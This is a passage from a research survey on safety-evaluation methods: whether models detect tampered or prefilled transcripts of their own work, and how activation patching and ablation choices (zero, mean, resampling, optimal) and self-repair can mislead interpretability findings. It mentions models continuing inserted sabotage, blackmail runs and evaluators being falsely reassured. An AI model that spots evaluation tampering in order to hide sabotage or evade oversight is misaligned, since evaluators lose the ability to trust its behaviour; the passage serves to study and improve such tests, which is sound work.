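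This bias can look like self-recognition. For example, a model might solve 70% of its tasks while the other models in the comparison solve 40%. If it cannot tell which transcripts are its own, but labels every success as its own and every failure as another model's, it will be right about 70% of its own transcripts and 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. If the two success rates were reversed, the same labelling rule would give 35%. Comparing successes only with successes, and failures only with failures, would remove the effect.

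One odd cue came from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source tool for running evaluations. Inspect stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When the researchers reloaded these transcripts and sent them to another model, Inspect added the identifier to the end of the message as a tag of encoded characters. The tag did not appear in the transcript viewer, but the model received it. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, remarking that it would not insert hidden tracking data into a reply.

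With so many cues available, scores depend heavily on the setting. These are balanced accuracies under one wording of the question:

| Model | Coding transcripts | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 74% |

Opus 4.5 fell from 80% to 52% on the coding transcripts with another wording, which asked for reasoning before the answer. A stable ability to recognise one's own work shouldn't vary this much. More likely, each model picks up on incidental differences between the transcripts it is shown.

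### Models rarely mention it unprompted

All these detection rates were measured by asking the models. To see what models do when they aren't asked, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations, in various ways, and gave the conversations to 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80 when asked to rate how likely it was that a given turn had a different source. But every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases when asked only to continue the conversation.

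In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a reply with a passage about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it responded to the user's distress and ignored the passage.

That silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed, especially because the system prompt told the models to continue naturally. The original turns came from public datasets, so the experiment also tests whether a model can detect a turn that doesn't match the others, which is different from recognising its own writing.

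Models notice edits to their reasoning even less. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight models, altering half of the chains of thought. Even when warned that their reasoning might have been modified, the models were only modestly better than chance at telling which chains had been altered. On two of the three sets of problems, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without the warning, the models performed at chance throughout.

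The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general sense of when reasoning looks abnormal. When told that the reasoning had been edited, the models found an inserted irrelevant step 43–90% of the time, but found deleted or paraphrased steps only a few per cent of the time.

An earlier informal study by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025), which Napa and colleagues summarise, found similar results with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on maths problems. The models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Sabotage inserted into a safety test usually does both, so the rates from maths problems probably understate how often models would notice it.

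None of this conflicts with the results for Opus 4.5. Open-weight models did badly on the preference questions too, and outside researchers can't prefill the hidden reasoning of the leading closed models.

A model can also react to an edit without identifying it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while 19 open-weight models were answering simple factual questions. Depending on the model, 62–97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1–46% included a remark that something was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% mentioned that a word had been substituted. Models that commented usually blamed the user, a typo or a joke of their own, and one apologised for having written "Rowboat".

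Cetoli also found that the text after each swap was less predictable to all 19 models than their normal answers, and took this as a sign that they detect the interference. But nonsense makes any text harder to predict, so a better baseline for that claim would be the same nonsense in a passage that isn't presented as the model's own writing.

### How a model reacts to its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, made a comparison closer to this, using fluent replies from different models. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is a measure of how undecided it is about the next token:

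H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and p(v) is the probability of v. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5. Nats are the unit of entropy when it is computed with natural logarithms.

Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own turns. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were one model writing more predictable prose, all five should have had low entropy on that model's answers. The gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on the others' was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap before it was trained as an assistant.

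Surprise explains part of the effect. The models internally represent how unexpected the latest token was, and this influences how spread out their next prediction is. A model's own text is mostly predictable to it, so its predictions stay confident. "Recognition" may therefore be too strong a word for some of the effect, since the model could react this way without representing who wrote the text.

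G. and Lindsey found that models can also report prefills when asked, but that these reports depend on a separate mechanism that operates only just before the answer. This is consistent with the gap between how models respond to inserted text and what they report about it. It also means that a prefill can change a model's continuation even if the model would never flag it. A less certain model produces more varied continuations, which could make it continue sabotage more or less often, and the entropy results don't show which.

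### What the repairs changed

The most effective way to match the target model's style was to give the model that wrote the insertion five of the target's own untampered answers. Opus 4.5's detection rates for the three kinds of tampering fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for thinking and from 66% to 3% for direct answers. Resistance also fell, but by less.

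Closed models don't accept prefilled reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, after a marker that opens a reasoning block. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned such a reply, it cited the unusual structure, mainly that marker, 97% of the time. Yet the style-matched insertions had the same marker and mostly went undetected. A model's stated reasons may therefore be a poor guide to what needs fixing, though the comparison isn't exact because the explanations came from a version of the test that let the model reason first.

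Asking one model to imitate another's style worked less well. In the 198 conversations, several models rated imitated and paraphrased turns as slightly more suspicious than plain replacements, presumably because the rewriting introduced its own artifacts.

With the hidden tags removed, Opus 4.5 attributed 10% of chat transcripts to someone else, down from 34%. On coding transcripts the share rose from 43% to 51%, but with only 47 transcripts per condition, that difference is within sampling noise. Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to inspect the raw requests sent to the model, because the transcript viewer would not have revealed this problem.

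Discarding runs in which the model denies writing the earlier turns would risk the same selection bias as discarding runs in which it remarks on tests. If the model mainly disowns transcripts it would refuse to continue, the remaining runs will overstate how often it continues sabotage. Reporting the rate with and without those runs would at least show how much the result depends on them.

Style matching also leaves the transcript off-policy. Resampling would avoid this, but it can't produce the first half of a sabotage attempt if the model never starts one.

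## Choosing a replacement for an internal activation

A person can read a rewritten email or an inserted line of reasoning and judge whether it looks natural. An activation is a list of numbers, so its replacement is harder to judge. Researchers still need to replace activations to find out which ones a model uses, because a probe alone can't show that.

Current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. These components add their outputs to a running total, which later components take as input. The model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

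Activation patching overwrites an activation with a value saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
2. Run it on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
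3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the Louvre run.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris, and repeat for other components.

A common metric is the logit difference, LD = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts the effect on a convenient scale:

effect = (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_second)

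If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the Louvre run and 2 after patching, the effect is 0.25. A component scores 0 if patching it leaves LD unchanged and 1 if patching it lowers LD all the way to −4.

The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds components that handle the language. The Italian prompt may miss the components that recall the city, because the city is the same in both runs.

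Much of the early work used a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) usually found at most one of these heads when they changed the second "John". When they changed the two names at the start instead, nearly all their techniques found all three.

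Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. In one of their tests, that probability averaged only 0.03 in the run they patched, so a component that worked against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03. They found only one of the two heads known to do this when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the logit difference.

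### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

The procedure above is called noising. It copies a value from the second run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising copies a clean value into the second run to see whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient. Because a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, it can pass one test and fail the other.

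Suppose component C produces a behaviour using signals from A and B. In an AND circuit, C needs both signals. In an OR circuit, either one is enough. Patching A alone gives these results:

| Circuit | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Behaviour returns |

Restoring A alone doesn't change the AND circuit's output because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A alone doesn't change the OR circuit's output because B still works. A researcher who only corrupted components one at a time (noising) would find every part of the AND circuit but miss both A and B in the OR circuit.

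Cues in a prompt can combine in the same way. In Gemma 3 12B's blackmail runs, the threat and the goal conflict acted much like the two inputs to an AND circuit.

Denoising can also make a late component look responsible for the whole behaviour. Its clean value already includes the effects of earlier components, so restoring it restores those effects too.

### Six replacement values

Noising and denoising need a suitable second prompt, which researchers don't always have. Write A(x) for a component's normal value on input x, M(x) for the model's normal output, and M(x, a) for its output when the researcher sets the component to a. These are the main choices of a:

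| Method | Replacement | Can it carry information about x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Gaussian noise | A(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, 9σ²) | Yes |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over many inputs X′ | No |
| Resample | A(X′), for one input X′ drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual | A(x′), where x′ is x with the relevant detail changed | Yes |
| Optimal | a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | No |

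In the Gaussian method, ε is random noise that researchers add to the model's numerical representation of certain words, such as the name of the landmark. Its standard deviation is three times σ, the usual variation in those representations. In the optimal method, L measures how far the altered output is from the normal one, and a* is the constant that minimizes this distance on average. Researchers find a* by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train the model.

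Suppose an activation is naturally 12 or 8, equally often, and the next step reads the value minus 10. Natural readings are therefore +2 and −2. Suppose also that this reading is the logit difference between answering yes and answering no. The model then says yes 88% of the time when the activation is 12 and 12% of the time when it is 8. The last column shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the altered answers from the original ones:

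| Method | Value | Reading | Chance of yes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 0.005% | 4.63 |
| Resample | 12 or 8 | +2 or −2 | 88% or 12% | 0.76 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.33 |

All three replacements remove the information about whether the activation was 12 or 8, but zero does 14 times as much damage as the mean. Zero produces a reading of −10, which is five times the size of any natural reading and pushes the next step overwhelmingly towards no. The damage is also ten times larger on inputs where the activation was 12 than on those where it was 8, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the component matters mainly for yes answers. The asymmetry is an artefact of where zero lies.

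Replacing the activation with its mean gives a reading of 0, which never occurs naturally but does the least damage here because it makes the model's prediction less confident. The mean is also the optimal constant, so its damage of 0.33 is due to deletion, and any damage above that comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing adds 0.43 under resampling and 4.3 under replacement with zero. Resampling uses only natural values, but half the time the value it inserts corresponds to the other kind of input.

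This ranking depends on what the next step does. Suppose it instead squares the reading's distance from 10. The natural readings, 12 and 8, then both give 4, so the model makes no use of the difference between them. Resampling still gives 4 and correctly shows no effect. Replacing the reading with the mean gives 0, and replacing it with zero gives 100. Either could change the model's behaviour considerably. Optimal ablation would choose 12 or 8 and do no damage.

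Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and found the same order as in the table, with zero ablation again the most damaging. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 88.9% as much as counterfactual ablation. Optimal and counterfactual ablation also ranked components most similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation was 0.59.

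Counterfactual values work well on tasks like IOI because the two prompts share nearly every word, so the inserted activation is consistent with the activations around it. But researchers have to design the pairs by hand for each task, and a good pair is hard to define for a behaviour as broad as deception. The value can also leak information about the original input, which hides some of the loss. Optimal ablation avoids both problems, though it can't eliminate spoofing if every possible value conveys some information to the model. It could also make the network perform the task in a way it doesn't normally use, because the constant is chosen to keep performance high.

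### When the choice changes the finding

Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise with swapping words, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the early-middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but found hardly any peak with swapped words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

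The likely reason is that noise disrupts the network's normal operation as well as removing the landmark. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers give the correct name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserves this pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged. With noise, the heads give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the clean outputs of the heads that normally direct the name movers then recovers only 49% of the lost logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap.

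Noise doesn't always exaggerate effects. On some arithmetic tasks, Zhang and Nanda found sharper peaks with swaps than with noise. When Li and Janson replaced the noise in the factual-recall experiment with an optimal constant, the strongest group of attention layers restored up to 42.6% of the lost probability at the last token, compared with 20.2% under noise. The share restored by a group of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The noise seems to have blurred the difference between these groups, though it sharpened the result for MLP blocks.

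The choice of replacement also affects how researchers grade a circuit, a small set of components and connections thought to perform a task. A faithfulness score measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, usually after the researcher replaces everything outside it. For indirect object identification (IOI), the usual score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit preserves.

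Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the faithfulness score of the published IOI circuit, originally 87%. Resampling activations gave lower scores than replacing them with their mean, and replacing individual connections gave higher scores than replacing whole components. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below zero. Using more prompts to calculate the mean also raised the score.

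The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 288%, because the model barely preferred either answer on the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

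Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement partly defines the task, and they illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, but replacing the activation with zero destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three search algorithms that relied on resampling failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the circuit implied by resampling as the correct one, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

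A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names can replace an activation with its mean across prompts, which keeps whatever the prompts have in common. To also find the components that make GPT-2 produce a name at all, the researcher needs something like zero, despite the artefacts it causes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used zero for a similar reason, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often distinguished poorly between groups of heads. It treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head in some way.

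### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 is very old, and newer tests are somewhat more reassuring. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zero and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with the mean, a difference well within the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6 points.

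*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 lead a model to add one to every sum. Overwriting a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each problem. The choice of replacement can make little difference when an ablation removes a behaviour this completely.

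Li and Subramani (2026) made the largest comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, then measured how much accuracy on each task fell when they replaced the activations in its own circuit, or in another task's, with zero or the mean. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97. With either replacement, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. For one of their two circuit-finding methods, the average difference was 0.7 points with zero and 1.6 with the mean.

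The circuit-finding method mattered much more than the replacement. For the same task, the two methods found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components on average, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

Replacement methods can give highly correlated results but different effect sizes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the 0.1% of neurons most strongly linked to language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zero and 6.2 with the mean. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than a point with all three. Each method therefore supports the conclusion that these neurons are specialised, but the measured effect on language tasks varies about threefold. Counterfactual values may do the most damage here because they carry evidence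 for a different answer, while zero and the mean need not favour any particular answer.

Faithfulness scores remain less stable. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept a chosen set of attention heads in Llama models and replaced all the others, and the scores varied more when the replacement was zero than when it was the mean activation. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one comparison set of heads scored highly when kept, but removing it did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. A set can score well because other heads could do the same job, or because zeroing the rest removes heads that were interfering with it.

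The result of an ablation can also depend heavily on what the researcher leaves in place. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, changing only how common the copied words were. The circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate when the researchers preserved every outgoing connection of each selected component than when they preserved only the selected connections. The second, stricter test showed that circuits with different parts were largely interchangeable, so a difference between two circuits needn't mean that the model processes the two kinds of input differently.

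### Testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information each component carries. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are equivalent for a given component. The researcher swaps the component's activations among those inputs and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

In the squaring example, the hypothesis would be that the next step uses only the reading's distance from 10. Swapping 12 and 8 should then leave the answer unchanged, and it does. If the next step also used whether the reading was above or below 10, the swap would change the answer and refute the hypothesis. Replacing the reading with the mean of 10 can't distinguish these two cases, since it is likely to damage the result in both.

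The full method treats every path through the network separately, so a component can receive different values on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the method impractical. It is also a very demanding test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained networks with most of their weights set to zero to make them easier to interpret, and checked proposed circuits by replacing everything outside them with its mean. This is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. In early experiments, one of causal scrubbing's conditions alone was much harder to satisfy, and the circuits passed another only on some tasks. If circuits from networks designed for interpretability have trouble passing causal scrubbing, I wouldn't expect current explanations of ordinary models to pass it.

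### When other components compensate

Every method described so far can miss an important component if the rest of the network compensates for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the model's preferred answer.

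Removing an important attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributes 10 points and the rest of the network restores 7, a standard ablation shows a loss of only 3.

McGrath and colleagues separate these quantities as direct and total effects. Let z be the component's original value, z′ its replacement, m the original values of everything downstream, and Y the output:

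direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

Here m′ is what the downstream components produce after the replacement. In the example, the direct effect of −10 is what the layer contributes to a normal run. The total effect of −3 is the relevant figure for someone planning to delete the layer from a deployed model.

Self-repair makes the name movers in GPT-2 small look surprisingly unimportant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the model's margin in favour of the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original values, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

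This resembles the OR circuit, in which noising either component alone has no effect. Real backups usually compensate only partly, so some effect tends to remain visible. But a perfectly dormant backup contributes nothing until the main component fails, and Gong and colleagues prove that measuring individual components in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component.

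Their solution is to measure each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components S:

score(u) = damage from removing u when S is already gone − damage from removing u when S is present

The score is high for components that become important only after the removal. It identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC dropped to 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, so the score was not just detecting damage.

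The evidence outside GPT-2 is weaker. Gong and colleagues added the highest-scoring heads to incomplete circuits in eight other models. These heads did better than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, but better than the next most important heads of the same type in only five. The score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged just 0.12 across twelve further tests.

Self-repair could be partly an artefact of ablation, since a deployed model doesn't normally lose an attention layer halfway through a sentence. Transformers rescale their running total before passing it to later components, so removing one contribution can make the others look larger. Gong and colleagues tested this by fixing the scale at its original value. The backup heads kept about 80% of their increase, so rescaling explains little of it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally disable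 parts of a network and so favour backups.

Li and Janson thought that dormant mechanisms were unlikely to matter much on complex tasks, because the redundancy would waste capacity. The Hydra results make me less confident of that, because factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model is not a toy task.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns, show signs of a similar problem. In *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), the score is a sum of contributions from each component, so the direct contributions are easy to calculate. However, they did not predict the effects of patching the same components. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. Nadaf suspects that redundant pathways compensate, which is plausible, but early layers could produce the same mismatch without any self-repair. McGrath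 and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they act through later layers.

An ablation can falsely reassure a safety evaluator. If overwriting a component barely changes how often a model sabotages its work, the component may have no role in sabotage, or it may drive the sabotage in normal runs while a backup takes over during the experiment. Measuring the component's direct contribution helps distinguish these cases, as does removing it together with the components that become more important in its absence. But each additional replacement makes it more likely that the rest of the network will receive a combination of values that the model would never normally produce.

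## When a patched activation leaves the model's natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a patch made entirely of natural values can produce an unnatural state. This applies to values copied from real runs, which seem safer than zeros because the model has produced them before.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and its natural values fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural state lies at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). A researcher who combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gets (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

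√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Each number occurs naturally, but the pair lies well outside the disc.

This is the worst case, and if both states are random points in the disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it. But if the two coordinates rise and fall together, the natural states form a thin diagonal band, and most patches will land outside that. Grant and colleagues show that the only convex regions without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are, which is unlikely to be true of a trained network. The same reasoning applies when a researcher patches a whole component, since later layers read its output together with everything else.

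### How far real methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured this displacement for three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can put this reconstruction in place of the original.
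- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions that carry a chosen variable, then swaps only the part of the activation along those directions. Boundless DAS also learns how many directions to use.

They tested mean differences and a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. To compare natural and patched activations, they used the earth mover's distance, which treats each set of points as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one set into the other:

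EMD = min over γ of Σ γᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖

Here γᵢⱼ is the share of the mass that moves from natural point hᵢ to patched point ĥⱼ. If the natural values are 0 and 4 and the patched values are 1 and 6, the plan with the least average movement moves half the mass from 0 to 1 and half from 4 to 6, for a distance of 1.5.

Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the baseline was the distance between two natural sets. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. Grant and colleagues note that this doesn't make earlier findings from these methods wrong, since an activation can move a long way without changing anything that matters.

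### Harmless displacement

Suppose the next layer reads only the sum of two coordinates. Changing them from (3, 4) to (103, −96) puts the activation far outside its natural range, but the sum is still 7 and the output stays the same. More generally, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The changes that W maps to zero make up its null space. Later layers may also be unaffected by other differences, for instance if they depend only on whether a value is positive or negative.

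Whether a displacement is harmless depends on the claim it is meant to support. Changing (3, 4) to (103, −96) doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it would mislead someone studying each coordinate's contribution, because the two contributions are now much larger and mostly cancel each other.

### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call a displacement pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning some part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. They illustrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It reads four numbers and passes them to three units:

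unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is above zero. Each class has two natural states, and subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show what happens when a researcher adds this difference to the B states:

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
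|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch works every time, but when it starts from (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced its normal way of recognising A.

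Grant and colleagues' projection check doesn't establish that leaving the natural range caused the effect. They project the patched state onto the nearest point between the natural A states, and because the answer is then no longer A, they take the cause as confirmed. But both patched states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states, and the network doesn't recognise that point as A. The projection therefore also removes the effect that came through unit 1, which the network normally uses. Their other suggestion, to check which units a patch switches on, works better here.

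To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a number supplied by the context. In natural states, the network answers C only when this number exceeds 1.25, but in the state patched through unit 3 the threshold drops to 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see the intended answer and no side effects. Testing every context is impossible for a real model, so they recommend at least checking whether an effect depends on context and reporting any displacement outside the null space.

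### The subspace illusion

Hand-built networks show that hidden pathways are possible. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, looked for them in real language models. They studied patches along a single direction v, a vector of length 1. If p and p′ are how far the original and donor activations extend along v, the patched activation is

h + (p′ − p)v

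For this to change the answer in the intended way, the two activations must differ along v, and later layers must respond to v. The two properties can come from unrelated sources:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

A patched direction can be the sum of a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later computation, and a dormant part, which can change the output but hardly varies on natural inputs. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to a value it never normally takes.

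Suppose, for example, that a small network turns an input x into the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. If x is 1 and the donor's input is 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches the donor's because the patch set h₂ to 2, although h₂ is zero on every natural input. Meanwhile h₃, which normally carries x to the output, is still 1. The match could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores x.

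Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the sentence. They searched in the layer-8 MLP block, which earlier work had not included in the circuit for this task, and in the running total that all components add to. In this table, removing more than 100% of the logit difference means that the model on average comes to prefer the other name:

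| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test. The researchers found an even stronger MLP direction after giving the MLP random weights, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the model and not on anything it has learned.

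They expect the illusion to be common because an MLP block often sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block can read their signal and could write to the same channel, even if it normally doesn't affect what passes between them.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions can reject correct explanations. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the original paper.

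Their example is the tiny network above. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries x, so (0, 0, 1) should be a good direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so by this test the correct direction would count as an illusion.

However, this calculation uses a vector less than half as long as the original. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. (A footnote in the reply suggests that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.) Even with rescaling, the test doesn't work on this network, because the illusory direction also passes. The network has only one output, so a patch along the single direction that affects it always transfers the whole answer. GPT-2's MLP block writes to 768 dimensions,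 so it may not have this problem.

The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that flips 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything relevant. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half without practical change, for example when the probability of the preferred name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several attention heads share the position signal, so a patch to one component will rarely flip the answer. That is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that the patch partly affects the model's confidence, not that it controls the answer.

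Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the donor's answer. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the illusion seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

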